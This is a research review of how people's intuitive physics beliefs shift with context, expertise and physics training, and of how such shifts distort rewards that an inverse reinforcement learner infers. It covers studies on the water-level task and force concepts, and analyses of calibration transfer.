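Gizdov, Procopio and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the Object Representations Underlying Human Physical Reasoning*, compared these results with image-segmentation networks, programs that learn to mark which pixels belong to each object. The networks filled in notches more than people did early in training and less by the end. All 16 versions matched the size of the human effect at some point in between. Gizdov and colleagues see this as support for the idea that limited resources lead people to use coarse shapes. But they also found that an ordinary geometric smoothing method with one adjustable number fits people's answers equally well. The networks show how coarse shapes could arise in a system that is learning to see, but they don't show that people use such shapes to save effort.

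The error is small for reward inference, since an object moving at 1 metre per second covers only 3 centimetres in 31 milliseconds. How an observer measures the shape could matter more. *Physics versus graphics as an organizing dichotomy in cognition* (2025) argues that people's mental simulations keep the physics of a scene separate from its detailed appearance. If so, a person could draw an object's outline accurately but plan with a cruder version of it, and the observer couldn't tell from the drawing which shape the person had used.

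### What the account predicts in advance

The evidence that people mix strategies is stronger than the evidence that they choose the mixture by weighing accuracy against effort. The torque-difference effect would arise if people sometimes simulated, whatever their reason. The training experiment is a better test of whether people weigh the two, because the account predicts which group should use the weight rule more. But the experiment varied only how often the rule was right, and the effort stayed the same.

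None of these studies measured the effort directly. Smith and colleagues set the value of a right answer at 1 and subtracted a penalty for the effort of each strategy, trying values from 0.03 to 0.27 for simulation. They assumed that checking for symmetry takes the least effort and simulating takes the most. When all the penalties are low, the weight rule is almost never worth using, and when they are high, guessing is best. In between, if the penalty for the weight rule is fairly low, the most efficient mixture of strategies is close to the one people used. People's behaviour could therefore be efficient, but other penalties in the same range would have made quite different behaviour efficient.

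The result also depends on which rules people think of. Smith and colleagues repeated the calculation with a distance rule, under which the side with its blocks further out falls. The best strategy then often included that rule, and sometimes left out simulation. People didn't seem to use the distance rule in the first three experiments, perhaps because it didn't occur to them. If so, an observer has to know which ideas a problem brings to mind before using the formula to predict which one a person will use. diSessa's knowledge in pieces also leaves open which ideas a problem will bring to mind.

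The account can also explain earlier findings. Smith and colleagues suggest that animation improves predictions because it makes a scene easier to simulate, and that people simulate when catching a ball because they need to know exactly where it will land. Both explanations are plausible, but they came after the results. To predict a new case, researchers would need to measure effort separately. They could give people a second task to do at the same time and see how much worse their predictions get. They could also test whether people with a short digit span (the number of digits they can repeat from memory), which Wang and Ullman measured in one of their experiments, switch to rules sooner.

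Differences between people also make prediction harder. Smith and colleagues' model predicted better when they let its settings vary from person to person, and differences in choice of strategy alone accounted for about 80 percent of the improvement. Some people almost never used the weight rule, while others used it almost whenever they could. The researchers can't tell whether simulating takes more effort for some people or whether people differ in how well they think the rule works. Either way, a reward learner couldn't rely on the group's mix of strategies to model an individual.

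The prediction about stakes has the least support. Paying people didn't help them imagine two balls, and letting students leave early for a correct answer didn't improve their first attempts at Cronin and colleagues' shop problem. Smith and colleagues didn't pay people for accuracy, so their experiments don't test the prediction. If stakes matter, a person's internal model depends on how much they care about the outcome, which is what a reward learner tries to infer. Someone stacking plastic cups might use the weight rule and let a few fall, then simulate carefully when stacking crystal. An observer who assumed they simulated carefully both times would conclude that they didn't mind dropping the plastic cups at all, when they may have minded too little to think it through.

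## Does expertise make a person's beliefs more consistent?

Someone who knows the right laws and applies them everywhere is both accurate and consistent. If everyone were this expert, reward inference would be easier, because an observer could use the true dynamics for $\hat T$ and skip calibration. Partial expertise is a much weaker guarantee of consistency. If 90 percent of people are right in each of two contexts, at least 80 percent must be right in both, but if only 50 percent are right in each, it's possible that nobody is right in both.

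People can become experts by handling objects or by studying physics. These may affect accuracy and consistency differently.

### Cyclists and wheels

*Understanding wheel dynamics* (Proffitt, Kaiser and Whelan, 1990) found that bicycle racers and high-school physics teachers misunderstand wheels in much the same way as undergraduates do, even though the racers have spent thousands of hours around wheels. The undergraduates made large errors both when they solved problems and when they watched wheels in motion.

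One of these errors concerns the path of a reflector on a bicycle wheel. Access Magazine reports that experienced cyclists and physics teachers think the path loops back on itself. If the wheel has radius $r$, the reflector is a distance $b$ from the axle, and the bicycle moves at speed $v$, the reflector's forward speed is

$$v_x = v\left(1 - \frac{b}{r}\cos\theta\right)$$

where $\theta$ is the angle the wheel has turned since the reflector was at the bottom. The path could loop back only if $b$ were greater than $r$, which would put the reflector outside the wheel. With a 34-centimetre wheel and a reflector 25 centimetres from the axle, the reflector still moves forward at 26 percent of the bicycle's speed at the bottom and at 174 percent at the top.

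According to Proffitt and colleagues, people make errors about both wheels and the spinning satellite because the motion depends on more than one property, including how the mass is distributed. For example, a solid disc rolling down a slope accelerates a third faster than a hoop of the same size and weight, because all of the hoop's mass is at the rim.

Riding a bicycle also gives people little reason to correct these errors, because nothing goes wrong when they are mistaken about the reflector, whereas they find out at once if they misjudge a corner. Practice may therefore improve only the beliefs that people act on, which would be enough for an observer who wants to interpret their riding.

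### Waitresses, bartenders and tilted glasses

Practice might even make people less accurate. McAfee and Proffitt argued that people who draw the water's surface as tilted may be judging it relative to the container rather than the ground. Hecht and Proffitt (1995), in *The Price of Expertise*, reasoned that serving drinks should strengthen this habit, because servers have to watch how close the liquid is to the rim.

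In a Munich study, 120 people, including waitresses who carried up to five one-litre mugs in each hand at the Oktoberfest, drew the water surface in a glass tilted by 50 degrees. A drawing counted as correct if the surface was within 5 degrees of horizontal. Of the 40 waitresses and bartenders, 32.5 percent were correct, compared with 52.5 percent of the 40 housewives and bus drivers. Waitresses with more years of service also tended to make larger errors (a correlation of 0.41).

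Among the people who made large errors, the waitresses and bartenders seemed the most surprised by the right answer, and some accepted that the surface stays level only after the experimenter showed them. Their surprise suggests that they had not just misread the question.

Most of the difference between the groups came from the men. Among the men, 15 of 20 bus drivers were right, compared with 8 of 20 bartenders. Among the women, 6 of 20 housewives and 5 of 20 waitresses were right. The correlation with years of service is also uncertain. With only 20 waitresses, a correlation at least that strong, in either direction, would occur by chance about 7 percent of the time.

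Two years later, Vasta and colleagues (1997), in *Experience and the Water-Level Task Revisited*, found the opposite in North America. Bartenders, waiters and waitresses were more accurate than salespeople and clerical workers of similar age, gender and education. Vasta and colleagues attributed the conflict to having matched their groups more closely. The studies also differed in country and comparison occupations, and with only about 20 people in each group, either result could have been due to chance.

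Tenney, Rochford and colleagues (2026), in *A Replication Examining Occupational Experience and Performance on the Water-Level Task*, repeated the 1995 Oktoberfest study with a preregistered plan. They analysed drawings from 200 servers and bartenders and from 170 people who had never served drinks. The average errors were almost identical, at 9.2 degrees for those with experience and 9.5 for those without. The study had a more than 99 percent chance of detecting a difference as large as the one found in 1995.

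The table shows how many people in each group drew the surface correctly.

| Group | 1995 study | 2026 study |
|---|---|---|
| Servers | 25% of 20 | 65% of 146 |
| Bartenders | 40% of 20 | 43% of 54 |
| Bus drivers | 75% of 20 | 29% of 17 |
| Students | 73% of 40 | 54% of 153 |
| Housewives | 30% of 20 | not tested |

Many bus drivers declined to take part in 2026 or didn't speak German, so the new study barely retested the comparison that had produced most of the original effect. Its results still make it unlikely that experience greatly lowers the success rate. Overall, 59 percent of the experienced group and 51 percent of the others answered correctly. Given the size of the groups, this is consistent with an effect of experience anywhere from a 2-point decrease to an 18-point increase.

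Tenney and colleagues also doubt the original explanation, because the servers they watched seemed more concerned with putting heavy mugs down quickly than with avoiding spills. They conclude that serving drinks probably makes no meaningful difference to how people draw the water.

These studies provide little evidence about consistency. Each person in Munich drew only one tilted glass, so the drawings can't show whether servers hold the same belief across tasks. Nobody compared a server's drawing with how they tilted a real mug, which is the comparison a reward learner would need.

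### What physics training leaves in place

Formal instruction has a clearer effect on accuracy. Physics courses improve people's pendulum drawings. In the 2026 study, years of physics education was the only personal characteristic reliably related to smaller errors with the tilted glass, though the relationship was weak (rank correlation of −0.19). *Grounding Intuitive Physics in Perceptual Experience* cites a 1991 study in which even fourth-year physics students had misconceptions about falling objects.

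Knowing a principle doesn't ensure that someone uses it. Hecht and Proffitt cite a 1984 study of tilted containers in which about a third of the people who could explain that water stays level drew it sloping, and about a third of those who didn't know the principle drew it level. Predicting people's drawings from whether they knew the principle would therefore be wrong for about a third of them.

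Training may also change people's considered answers more than their quick ones. Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty tested this in 2001 using representational momentum, the tendency to remember a moving object that vanishes as having travelled further than it did. This error can show how people expected the object to continue. People with physics training answered explicit questions about motion correctly, but their memory errors fitted impetus theory. Cognition and Culture's *How persistent are intuitive (erroneous) beliefs?* describes a result of this kind and asks whether people ever fully internalise scientific knowledge.

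*Evidence for Inferential Isolation* goes further, citing the 2001 study and an earlier one as evidence that these quick expectations don't depend on what a person knows about science. But knowledge of how a particular kind of object behaves can affect them, even if a course on Newton's laws doesn't. In *Conceptual Effects on Representational Momentum* (1996), the size of the error varied with how the object normally moves in the real world.

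It's also unclear how far these memory errors reflect beliefs that guide action. Part of the forward shift may occur because people's eyes keep moving after the object vanishes. Quick responses also don't always follow impetus theory, since the students in the pendulum study placed the bucket much as Newton's laws would predict. Fast tasks may draw on several kinds of knowledge, so experts under time pressure don't necessarily revert to impetus theory.

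The time people take to judge scientific statements is also evidence that early ideas persist. In 2012, Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel gave 150 college students 200 statements from subjects such as astronomy, evolution and waves. According to Scientific American, half the statements fit early intuitions and half conflicted with them. For example, "bricks have weight" fits intuition and "bubbles have weight" doesn't, although both are true. Shtulman and Young, in *Tempering the tension between science and intuition*, report that people judge the counterintuitive statements more slowly and less accurately.

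In a later study, Shtulman and Kelsey Harrington compared 104 adults with an average age of 20 and 48 with an average age of 65. They concluded that early theories persist more than four decades after people learn the scientific ones. Occidental College quotes Shtulman as saying that scientific knowledge serves to "mask, rather than replace" intuition.

A delay alone doesn't prove this, because people may be slower to recall facts they learned later or use less often. Experiments on floating partly avoid this problem. People quickly judge that a wooden ball is more likely to float than a lead ball of the same size. They take longer to give the same answer when the wooden ball is large and the lead one small, although the fact they need is equally familiar in both cases. The idea that big things sink seems to compete with what they know about wood and lead.

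An expert who hesitates and then answers correctly is still predictable for most purposes. But the delay matters to a reward learner if the expert sometimes has to act before correcting themselves. None of these experiments tested that, because participants judged statements or pictures and had no goal to pursue.

### A student with two models

Students who have taken physics can also give different answers to questions that look equivalent to a physicist. *Model analysis* (Bao and Redish, 2006) describes two questions that Richard Steinberg and Mel Sabella gave to engineering students. In both, an object moved vertically at a steady speed, so the upward and downward forces on it were equal. Ninety percent of the students got this right when the object was a metal sphere on a platform moving smoothly down, but only 54 percent did when it was a lift pulled up by a cable. For the lift, 36 percent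 said that the upward force was greater. Sabella later found that the direction in which each object moved made little difference.

Psychologists often treat inconsistent answers as a true level of knowledge plus random error. Bao and Redish propose that the inconsistency is part of what a student knows. They describe each student by the probability of using each of several models, where a model can be as simple as "a moving object always has a force pushing it along". If a student answers $m$ equivalent questions, and $n_i$ of the answers fit model $i$, the estimated probability is

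$$q_i = \frac{n_i}{m}$$

A student who always uses the same model is in a *pure* state, even if that model is wrong, and a student who uses several is in a *mixed* state.

A class average can't distinguish students who consistently use one model from students who switch between models. In an earlier version of *Model Analysis*, Bao and Redish imagine two classes of 100 students who each answer four questions using model A or model B. In one class, half the students always use A and the other half always use B. In the other class, every student uses A twice and B twice, in random order. Both classes use each model half the time.

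In the divided class, an observer who sees one of a student's answers can predict the other three perfectly. In the mixed class, a student who has used A on one question will use it on only one of the remaining three, so a prediction that the student will use A again is right a third of the time. If students chose at random for each question, that prediction would be right half the time.

Bao and Redish distinguish the classes by calculating how much each student mixes the models and averaging over the class:

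$$\rho_{AB} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sqrt{q_A^k\, q_B^k}$$

where $k$ labels the students and $N$ is the size of the class. In the divided class, one of the two probabilities is zero for every student, so $\rho_{AB}$ is 0. In the mixed class, both are one half, so it is 0.5.

This makes it possible for someone partway through learning physics to be less predictable than a beginner. Suppose a beginner uses a false model 90 percent of the time and the correct one 10 percent of the time, choosing independently for each problem. The chance that two of their answers come from the same model is

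$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

Suppose learners choose between a correct and an incorrect model on each problem, and at first they use the incorrect one 90 percent of the time. If each choice is independent, the chance that they use the same model on two problems is 0.82. After some teaching, they use each model half the time, and the chance falls to 0.5. If they later use the correct model 90 percent of the time, it returns to 0.82. They are least consistent in the middle, even though their accuracy rises throughout.

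The loss of consistency can matter more to a reward learner than the gain in accuracy. Suppose this person is steering a drifting spacecraft and turns off the engine. They would do this to stop if they were using the false model, in which the craft needs a push to keep moving, but to keep coasting if they were using Newton's laws. If both goals are equally likely beforehand, an observer who knows how likely the beginner is to use each model can be 90 percent sure that they want to stop. When the same person is halfway through learning, the observer can't infer anything about their goal from seeing them turn off the engine.

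### Before and after a physics course

To see whether real students pass through such a stage, Bao and Redish analysed answers to five questions about force and motion from the Force Concept Inventory, given by 778 students in 14 introductory classes at the University of Maryland. All the classes had the same kind of lectures. In half, a teaching assistant also solved problems at the board each week, and in the other half, students worked through guided tutorials in small groups.

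In the table, the correct model is that a net force changes an object's motion, and the false one is that a force always acts in the direction of motion. The last column is $\rho_{AB}$ for these two models.

| Classes | Answers fitting the correct model | Answers fitting the false model | Mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional, before | 27% | 68% | 0.22 |
| Traditional, after | 46% | 50% | 0.25 |
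| Tutorial, before | 27% | 69% | 0.23 |
| Tutorial, after | 66% | 31% | 0.28 |

Bao and Redish conclude that after a traditional course, a typical student uses the correct model on about half the questions and the false one on the rest. The mixing figures suggest that students varied more than this. Students who divided five answers between the models as evenly as possible, three to two, would have a mixing score of 0.49, and those who divided them four to one would score 0.40. An average of 0.25 therefore means that roughly 50 to 65 percent of the students used both models and the others used only one, ignoring the few answers that fit neither.

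By the same calculation, about 45 to 55 percent of the students in these classes were already using both models before the course, so many did not start with one firm misconception. Teaching increased the mixing only slightly. The tutorial classes, which Bao and Redish describe as fairly consistent after teaching, ended with the highest mixing figure.

Five questions are also too few to separate mixed beliefs from occasional slips. A student who understood force perfectly, but chose an answer from the false model on one question in ten, would have a 41 percent chance of appearing to use both models. Such slips could explain much of the mixing in the tutorial classes.

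The traditional course made students' answers harder to predict from the overall pattern in the class. Before the course, guessing that every answer would fit the false model would have been right 68 percent of the time. Afterward, the best single guess would have been right only 50 percent of the time. In the tutorial classes, the accuracy of the best guess barely changed, from 69 to 66 percent, but the best guess switched to the correct model.

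Following the same people over time is a better way to test for an inconsistent middle stage. Bao and Redish cite a study that followed trainee teachers over many weeks. The trainees started consistently wrong, went through a period of mixed reasoning, and ended up consistently closer to the scientific view. Bao and Redish leave open whether learners in general follow this pattern.

A student's probabilities also depend on which questions the researcher asks. Suppose a student always uses Newton's laws for laboratory equipment and always uses the false model for lifts. On a test with four laboratory questions and one lift question, they appear to use Newton's laws 80 percent of the time. With one laboratory question and four lift questions, the figure is 20 percent. Someone who knew only these percentages would think the student was choosing partly at random, although the topic of each question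 is enough to predict the student's answer.

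## What happens to an inferred reward when dynamics beliefs change between tasks?

Someone who uses Newton's laws for laboratory equipment and a false rule for lifts has two internal models. A researcher using calibration transfer may measure one of them and apply it where the person is using the other. The resulting error in the inferred reward depends on how the two models differ, and it is easiest to work out for a single choice between two actions.

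### Two buttons and two bins

Suppose a person presses one of two buttons, and a ball then lands in a red bin (outcome X) or a blue bin (outcome Y). They believe that button 1 sends the ball to the red bin with probability $p_1$, and that button 2 does so with probability $p_2$. They therefore expect these rewards:

$$Q_1 = p_1 R_X + (1-p_1)R_Y, \qquad Q_2 = p_2 R_X + (1-p_2)R_Y$$

The difference between them is

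$$Q_1 - Q_2 = (p_1 - p_2)(R_X - R_Y) = cD$$

where $D$ is how much more the person values the red bin, and $c$, the contrast, is how much more likely they think the red bin is if they press button 1. Under the usual choice rule with $\alpha = 1$, the log-odds of pressing button 1 (the logarithm of its probability divided by that of button 2) equal $cD$.

A learner can estimate the log-odds by counting button presses, then divide by $c$ to find $D$. If calibration gave a contrast of $c_A$ but the person is now acting on $c_B$, the learner infers

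$$\hat D = \frac{c_B D}{c_A} = D \times \frac{c_B}{c_A}$$

Suppose that during calibration a person believes button 1 leads to the red bin 90 percent of the time and button 2 does so 10 percent of the time, so $c_A = 0.8$. In the target task, they believe the figures are 30 and 70 percent, so $c_B = -0.4$. They prefer the red bin by $D = 2$. The log-odds of pressing button 1 are $c_B D = -0.8$, so they press it about 31 percent of the time. The learner divides −0.8 by $c_A = 0.8$, infers $D = -1$, and wrongly concludes that the person prefers the blue bin.

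The table keeps $c_A = 0.8$ and $D = 2$ and varies the beliefs in the target task.

| Believed chance of red, button 1 and button 2 | $c_B$ | Presses button 1 | Inferred $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 1.0 | 88% | 2.5 |
| 90% and 10% | 0.8 | 83% | 2 |
| 70% and 30% | 0.4 | 69% | 1 |
| 50% and 50% | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| 30% and 70% | −0.4 | 31% | −1 |
| 10% and 90% | −0.8 | 17% | −2 |

If the person merely becomes less sure what the buttons do, the learner underestimates the preference but gets its direction right. This may do little harm. An assistant that can put the ball in either bin equally easily would still choose red if it thought $D$ was 1. It would go wrong only if it had to weigh the red bin against something else, for instance by refusing to give up 1.5 units of reward for an outcome worth 2. If the learner had inferred a reversed preference, the assistant would choose the blue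 bin every time.

With more than two outcomes, the learner can get the order wrong even if every contrast keeps its sign. Suppose that, compared with the blue bin, the person values the red bin 2 more and a green bin 1.5 more. If their contrast has halved for red but stayed the same for green, the learner infers values of 1 for red and 1.5 for green, and concludes that the person likes green best.

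A change in beliefs does no harm if it leaves the contrast unchanged. For example, someone whose beliefs move from 90 and 10 percent to 80 and 0 percent still has a contrast of 0.8. But a small contrast during calibration can lead to large errors, because the learner divides by it. If the person thought during calibration that the buttons were almost equivalent, with $c_A = 0.1$, and now has a contrast of 0.8, the learner infers a preference of 16 instead of 2.

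Misjudging a quantity, such as the strength of gravity, will often make a contrast larger or smaller. Switching between a rule and a simulation can easily reverse the contrast, because the weight rule and an accurate simulation can predict that the same balance beam will tip in opposite directions.

More observations of the same choice would only make the learner more confident in the wrong answer. If the preference were −1 and the contrast 0.8, the person would press button 1 in 31 percent of choices, which is exactly how often they press it. After 100 presses, the learner's estimate would be about −1 with a standard error of 0.27, so the true value of 2 would be 11 standard errors away.

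### Inferring beliefs and rewards together

The learner could instead drop the calibrated contrast and estimate $c_B$ and $D$ together from the target task. But the button presses determine only their product, −0.8. The person might prefer red by 2 and have a contrast of −0.4, or prefer blue by 1 and have a contrast of 0.8. Because the contrast must be between −1 and 1, the learner can conclude that the person prefers one bin by at least 0.8, but not which one.

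A second task with the same bins doesn't solve the problem if the person's beliefs there are also unknown. If the log-odds in the second task are 1.6, the second contrast must be −2 times the first, but reversing both contrasts and the preference would still give the same behaviour. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that observing someone in two environments with sufficiently different dynamics determines their rewards up to a constant. The proof helps only if the observer knows which dynamics the person assumes in each environment.

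One way to choose between the explanations is to start with an expectation about the person's beliefs. In *A Bayesian Approach to Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Wei, Zeng and colleagues (2023) estimate rewards and beliefs together, using a setting for how accurate they expect the person's beliefs to be. They point out that without a constraint like this, nobody can distinguish a high reward from an overly optimistic belief about getting it. They mainly want to train programs that perform well from limited data, and assuming that the expert has accurate beliefs helps with that. In the button example, the same assumption would mislead the learner if the buttons really worked as the person thought during calibration. It would favour a contrast of 0.8, and the learner would again infer a preference of −1.

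Another way is to restrict the forms that beliefs and rewards can take. In *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, Kwon, Schrater and colleagues (2020) extended inverse rational control to continuous movement. Their simulated agent sees a firefly blink once and has to steer to that spot, with no landmarks to show how far it has travelled. They trained a neural network to act well under many combinations of beliefs and rewards, each described by a few numbers. They then searched for the combination that made a given agent's movements most probable.

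The method closely recovered the agent's true settings from 500 simulated trials. This presumably works because the settings affect the agent's path in different ways, whereas a belief and a preference affect the button presses in exactly the same way. The simulated agents also belonged to the family that the method searches, but a real person's beliefs may fall outside it.

### Measuring beliefs first

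Reddy and colleagues (2018) used separate tasks to estimate a person's internal model of the dynamics and their rewards, an early example of calibration transfer. In the tasks with known rewards, the algorithm looks for a single internal model and a separate set of action values $Q_i$ for each task that make the person's actions as probable as possible. It applies a penalty wherever a task's action values don't follow from that task's reward and the shared internal model.

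The test used simulated users of a grid with 49 squares, each of which was the target in one of 49 possible tasks. Each user had mixed up the four movement buttons, for example by thinking that the button for "down" meant "left", but otherwise planned sensibly. A learner that assumed the user understood the buttons inferred poor rewards, while one that first estimated the user's beliefs about the buttons inferred accurate ones. Estimating beliefs and rewards together worked better than chance but much worse than estimating the beliefs first.

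In this test, the user had the same mistaken beliefs about the dynamics in every task and on every square, so the assumption that beliefs are shared across tasks was true by design. Reddy and colleagues also simulated users whose beliefs varied from square to square, and found those beliefs much harder to estimate. They didn't test reward inference on those users, so the experiment doesn't show how much the inferred rewards would degrade if beliefs changed between tasks.

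They also ran a study with 12 people, which tested assistance rather than reward inference. The participants played the moon-landing game with nine possible landing sites, and the researchers knew the goal throughout. After 9 to 18 practice rounds, each person played 45 rounds without help and 45 with it, and half of them started with the assisted rounds. To help, the program worked out where a player expected a button press to take the craft, then chose the action that would actually bring it closest to that point.

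With help, people landed successfully far more often and crashed far less often ($p < 0.0001$ for both). The help was based on an internal model inferred from earlier participants' unassisted play, and it matched a model fitted afterwards to each person's own play. People therefore seem to have shared the same false belief that the game ran more slowly than it did.

The improvement is weaker evidence that the estimated beliefs were accurate. The help also reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might have made landing easier whatever the players believed. Slowing the craft without using the estimated beliefs would have tested this. The nine tasks had the same display, controls and physics and differed only in the landing site, so a belief that held across all nine might not hold in a different kind of task.

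### How accurate does the model of the person have to be?

No learner will have a perfect model of a person, so it matters whether small errors in the model cause only small errors in the inferred reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, prove one discouraging and one encouraging result.

Hong and colleagues' discouraging result applies when actions can vary continuously, such as how hard to press a pedal. For any model of a person and any set of recorded actions, they can construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose inferred reward is badly wrong, with a squared error more than half the largest possible. The constructed person differs from the model only at the exact actions the observer recorded. A real person is unlikely to differ in just those places.

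The encouraging result needs a further condition, which roughly requires that once an action becomes less attractive as some reward rises, raising that reward further never makes it more attractive again. If $\theta$ stands for the true reward parameters and $\hat\theta$ for the inferred ones, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\hat\theta - \theta\|^2 \le \frac{2}{\kappa}\,\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{person}\,\|\,\text{model})\big]$$

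The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how badly the model predicts the person's choices when it has the right reward, and $\kappa$ measures how strongly the choices depend on the reward. As the model's predictions improve, the largest possible average error in the inferred reward shrinks in proportion to $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$.

For false beliefs about dynamics, Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself:

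$$\mathbb{E}\big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big] \le \frac{2|A|R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\,\Delta$$

Here $R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward for one step, and $\Delta$ is the largest total difference between the person's believed probabilities and the ones the learner assumes. With two actions, rewards of at most 1 and $\gamma = 0.9$, the bound is $400\Delta$. If the learner assigns one percentage point of probability to the wrong outcome, $\Delta$ is 0.02 and the bound is 8, though even a learner that expects the person to choose between the two actions at random has a divergence of at most 0.69. The bound is therefore a reason to improve the model, but it is too loose to predict how accurate an inferred reward will be.

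Hong and colleagues' encouraging result is also less reassuring when a belief reverses. The button example meets their condition as long as $D$ stays within fixed limits. With the right value of $D$, the learner's model predicts that the person will press button 1 in 83 percent of cases, but they do so in only 31 percent. Because this model error is large, the result allows a large error in the inferred reward.

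Their simulations suggest that the size of a person's false belief about dynamics is a poor indicator of how wrong the inferred reward will be. They built three small grids where a simulated person could settle for a nearby reward of 1 or cross dangerous ground to reach a more valuable goal. Moves went in an unintended direction 30 percent of the time, but the person believed this happened less often. As this belief became more wrong, both the inferred reward and the learner's predictions of the person's behaviour worsened faster in one grid than in the others. Across the grids, the divergence between predicted and actual choices was a better indicator of the reward error than the error in the person's belief.

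They also recorded 10 people playing a moon-landing game, who often crashed because they didn't allow properly for gravity. The researchers combined these attempts into one model that imitated human play, then gave the learner a series of models ranging from near-perfect play to this imitation. The error in the inferred reward fell as the models got closer to the imitation. This is encouraging, but the reward was a single number, the position of the landing pad, and everyone played the same game. Better models of play in one context may not help in another.

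In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2022) ask when a learner with a wrong model of behaviour is still guaranteed to infer a reward that gives the correct optimal policy or the correct ranking of all policies. Nearly all the behaviour models they consider lose this guarantee when the assumed dynamics are wrong.

Suppose, for example, that an action can lead to two places, and the learner thinks they are equally likely. The learner can't distinguish rewards of 2 for the first place and 0 for the second from the reverse, because the action is worth 1 on average either way. If the first place is really 90 percent likely, the action is worth 1.8 under the first pair of rewards and 0.2 under the second. Skalse and Abate say that similar dynamics presumably lead to similar rewards, but their test is all-or-nothing, so it can't distinguish a slight error from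 a disastrous one.

Skalse and Abate replaced it with a graded measure in a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They conclude that very mild errors in the behavioural model can lead to very large errors in the reward. They also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between rewards directly. Preferences of 0.01 and −0.01 are very close but have opposite meanings, while preferences of 2 and 200 are far apart but favour the same bin. In Skalse and Abate's measure, two rewards are at distance zero only if they rank all policies in the same order.

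The button example shows how a slight change in beliefs can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose the person believes during calibration that the two buttons' chances of red are 50.5 and 49.5 percent, and later believes the reverse. Each belief has moved by only one percentage point, but the learner infers −2 instead of 2. However, the log-odds are only −0.02, so it would take about 40,000 presses to distinguish them from zero with reasonable confidence. After a few hundred presses, a careful learner would remain uncertain about the preference. Skalse and Abate describe their earlier framework as mainly about what happens with unlimited data, so such results are less alarming for a learner that keeps track of its uncertainty.

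*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) cites the 2022 paper for the conclusion that a wrong model of behaviour almost always produces an incorrect reward, and uses this to argue for learning how people behave from data instead of assuming it. But an incorrect reward can still be close to the true one, and the conclusion doesn't establish how large the error will usually be.

Some errors in the model are much less serious. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a learner that assumes the wrong $\alpha$, which sets how reliably people take the better action. This mistake only rescales the reward. If the person's $\alpha$ is 0.5 and the learner assumes 1, it infers a preference in the right direction but half as strong as the true one.

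The paper also allows for a person who is slightly wrong about their own objective, as long as one reward close to the true one explains their behaviour in every environment. Beliefs that change with context can violate this condition. A learner that always assumes a contrast of 0.8 would need a preference of 2 to explain the person's behaviour during calibration and −1 to explain it afterwards.

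### Is a change of context the main cause of error?

An inferred reward can also be wrong because the person is still learning during calibration, or because the choice rule doesn't describe how they choose. No study appears to have compared the sizes of the three causes in the same people. Rawat and Rust note that relatively little work has been done even on telling whether people choose badly because they can't work out the best action or because they have false beliefs.

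Hong and colleagues come closest to comparing how much different problems distort an inferred reward. They simulated people with false beliefs about dynamics, people who focused too much on immediate rewards, and people who hadn't finished learning. But they simulated each problem separately and chose its severity, so their results show that each can distort the inferred reward, but not which distorts it most in real people.

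A person's learning during calibration can cause errors as large as those from a change of context. Suppose a person has no idea what the buttons do for the first half of calibration, then settles on a contrast of 0.8. If the known preference is 2, they press button 1 50 percent of the time at first and 83 percent later. A learner that pools all the presses estimates a contrast of about 0.35, and then infers a preference of 4.6 in a target task where the true preference is 2. If the person had the buttons the wrong way round for three quarters of calibration, the learner would infer −4.6.

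A longer calibration can fix this problem if the person's beliefs settle. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) prove a related result about people who are still learning how good each action is. If they follow the exponential choice rule and their estimates converge on the truth, an observer can recover the reward values from how often they choose each action, because early mistakes make up a shrinking share of the data.

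If the observer knows only that a person's choices become nearly as good as the best available, the guarantees are much weaker. The observer can learn which action is best, even by assuming it is the one the person took last, but no method is guaranteed to recover how much better it is than the others. Knowing the best action might be enough for an assistant choosing a film for someone, but not for one deciding how much to spend on the film.

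The effect of an error in the choice rule depends on whether the error is the same in both tasks. If a person's $\alpha$ is 0.5 throughout and the learner assumes 1, calibration gives a contrast of 0.4 instead of 0.8. The log-odds in the target task are also half what they would be at $\alpha = 1$, so the two errors cancel and the learner infers the right preference. They cancel exactly for a single choice but may not for longer plans. If $\alpha$ changes between tasks, the inferred preference has the right direction but the wrong size.

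Other quirks of choice can reverse the inferred preference even when the person's beliefs stay the same. Suppose someone has a habit of pressing button 2, which lowers the log-odds of button 1 by 0.8 in every task. With a true contrast of 0.8 and a known preference of 2, the learner estimates a contrast of 0.4. If the person then prefers the red bin by only 0.5, their log-odds are −0.4 and the learner infers a preference of −1.

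The pendulum experiment by Smith and colleagues provides a little evidence about real people. People barely improved at catching the ball with practice, but their drawings had almost no relationship to their catches. Changing the task therefore mattered much more than practice, although some of the difference may have come from how people turned their beliefs into drawings.

The balance-beam experiment shows that what people have just learned can also affect their judgments. Two groups trained on different beams gave different answers about the same new beams. Neither experiment inferred anyone's preferences, so we can't tell from them how large the errors in an inferred reward would be.

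It's an open question which cause matters most for reward inference in general, but for calibration transfer, a change of context is probably the most serious. Calibration can measure a false belief that stays the same and absorb some stable quirks in how people choose, and running it longer reduces the errors from learning. None of this helps if the person switches to a different belief after calibration.

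## How can a reward learner detect and model beliefs that change with context?

A reward learner can check whether a person's beliefs carry over from one task to another by using two tasks whose goals it already knows. It fits an internal model to the person's behaviour in the first task and uses that model to predict what they will do in the second. If the predictions fail, the cause can't be a wrong guess about the goal.

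A reversed belief shows up quickly in such a test. In the button example, calibration gave a contrast of 0.8. A person with a known preference of 2 for the red bin should then press button 1 in 83 percent of choices. If their contrast is now −0.4, they will press it about 3 times in 10 choices. Under the calibrated model, the chance of a count that low is about 3 in 10,000. A weakened belief is harder to detect. If the contrast has halved to 0.4, the learner needs about 60 choices for an 80 percent chance of noticing.

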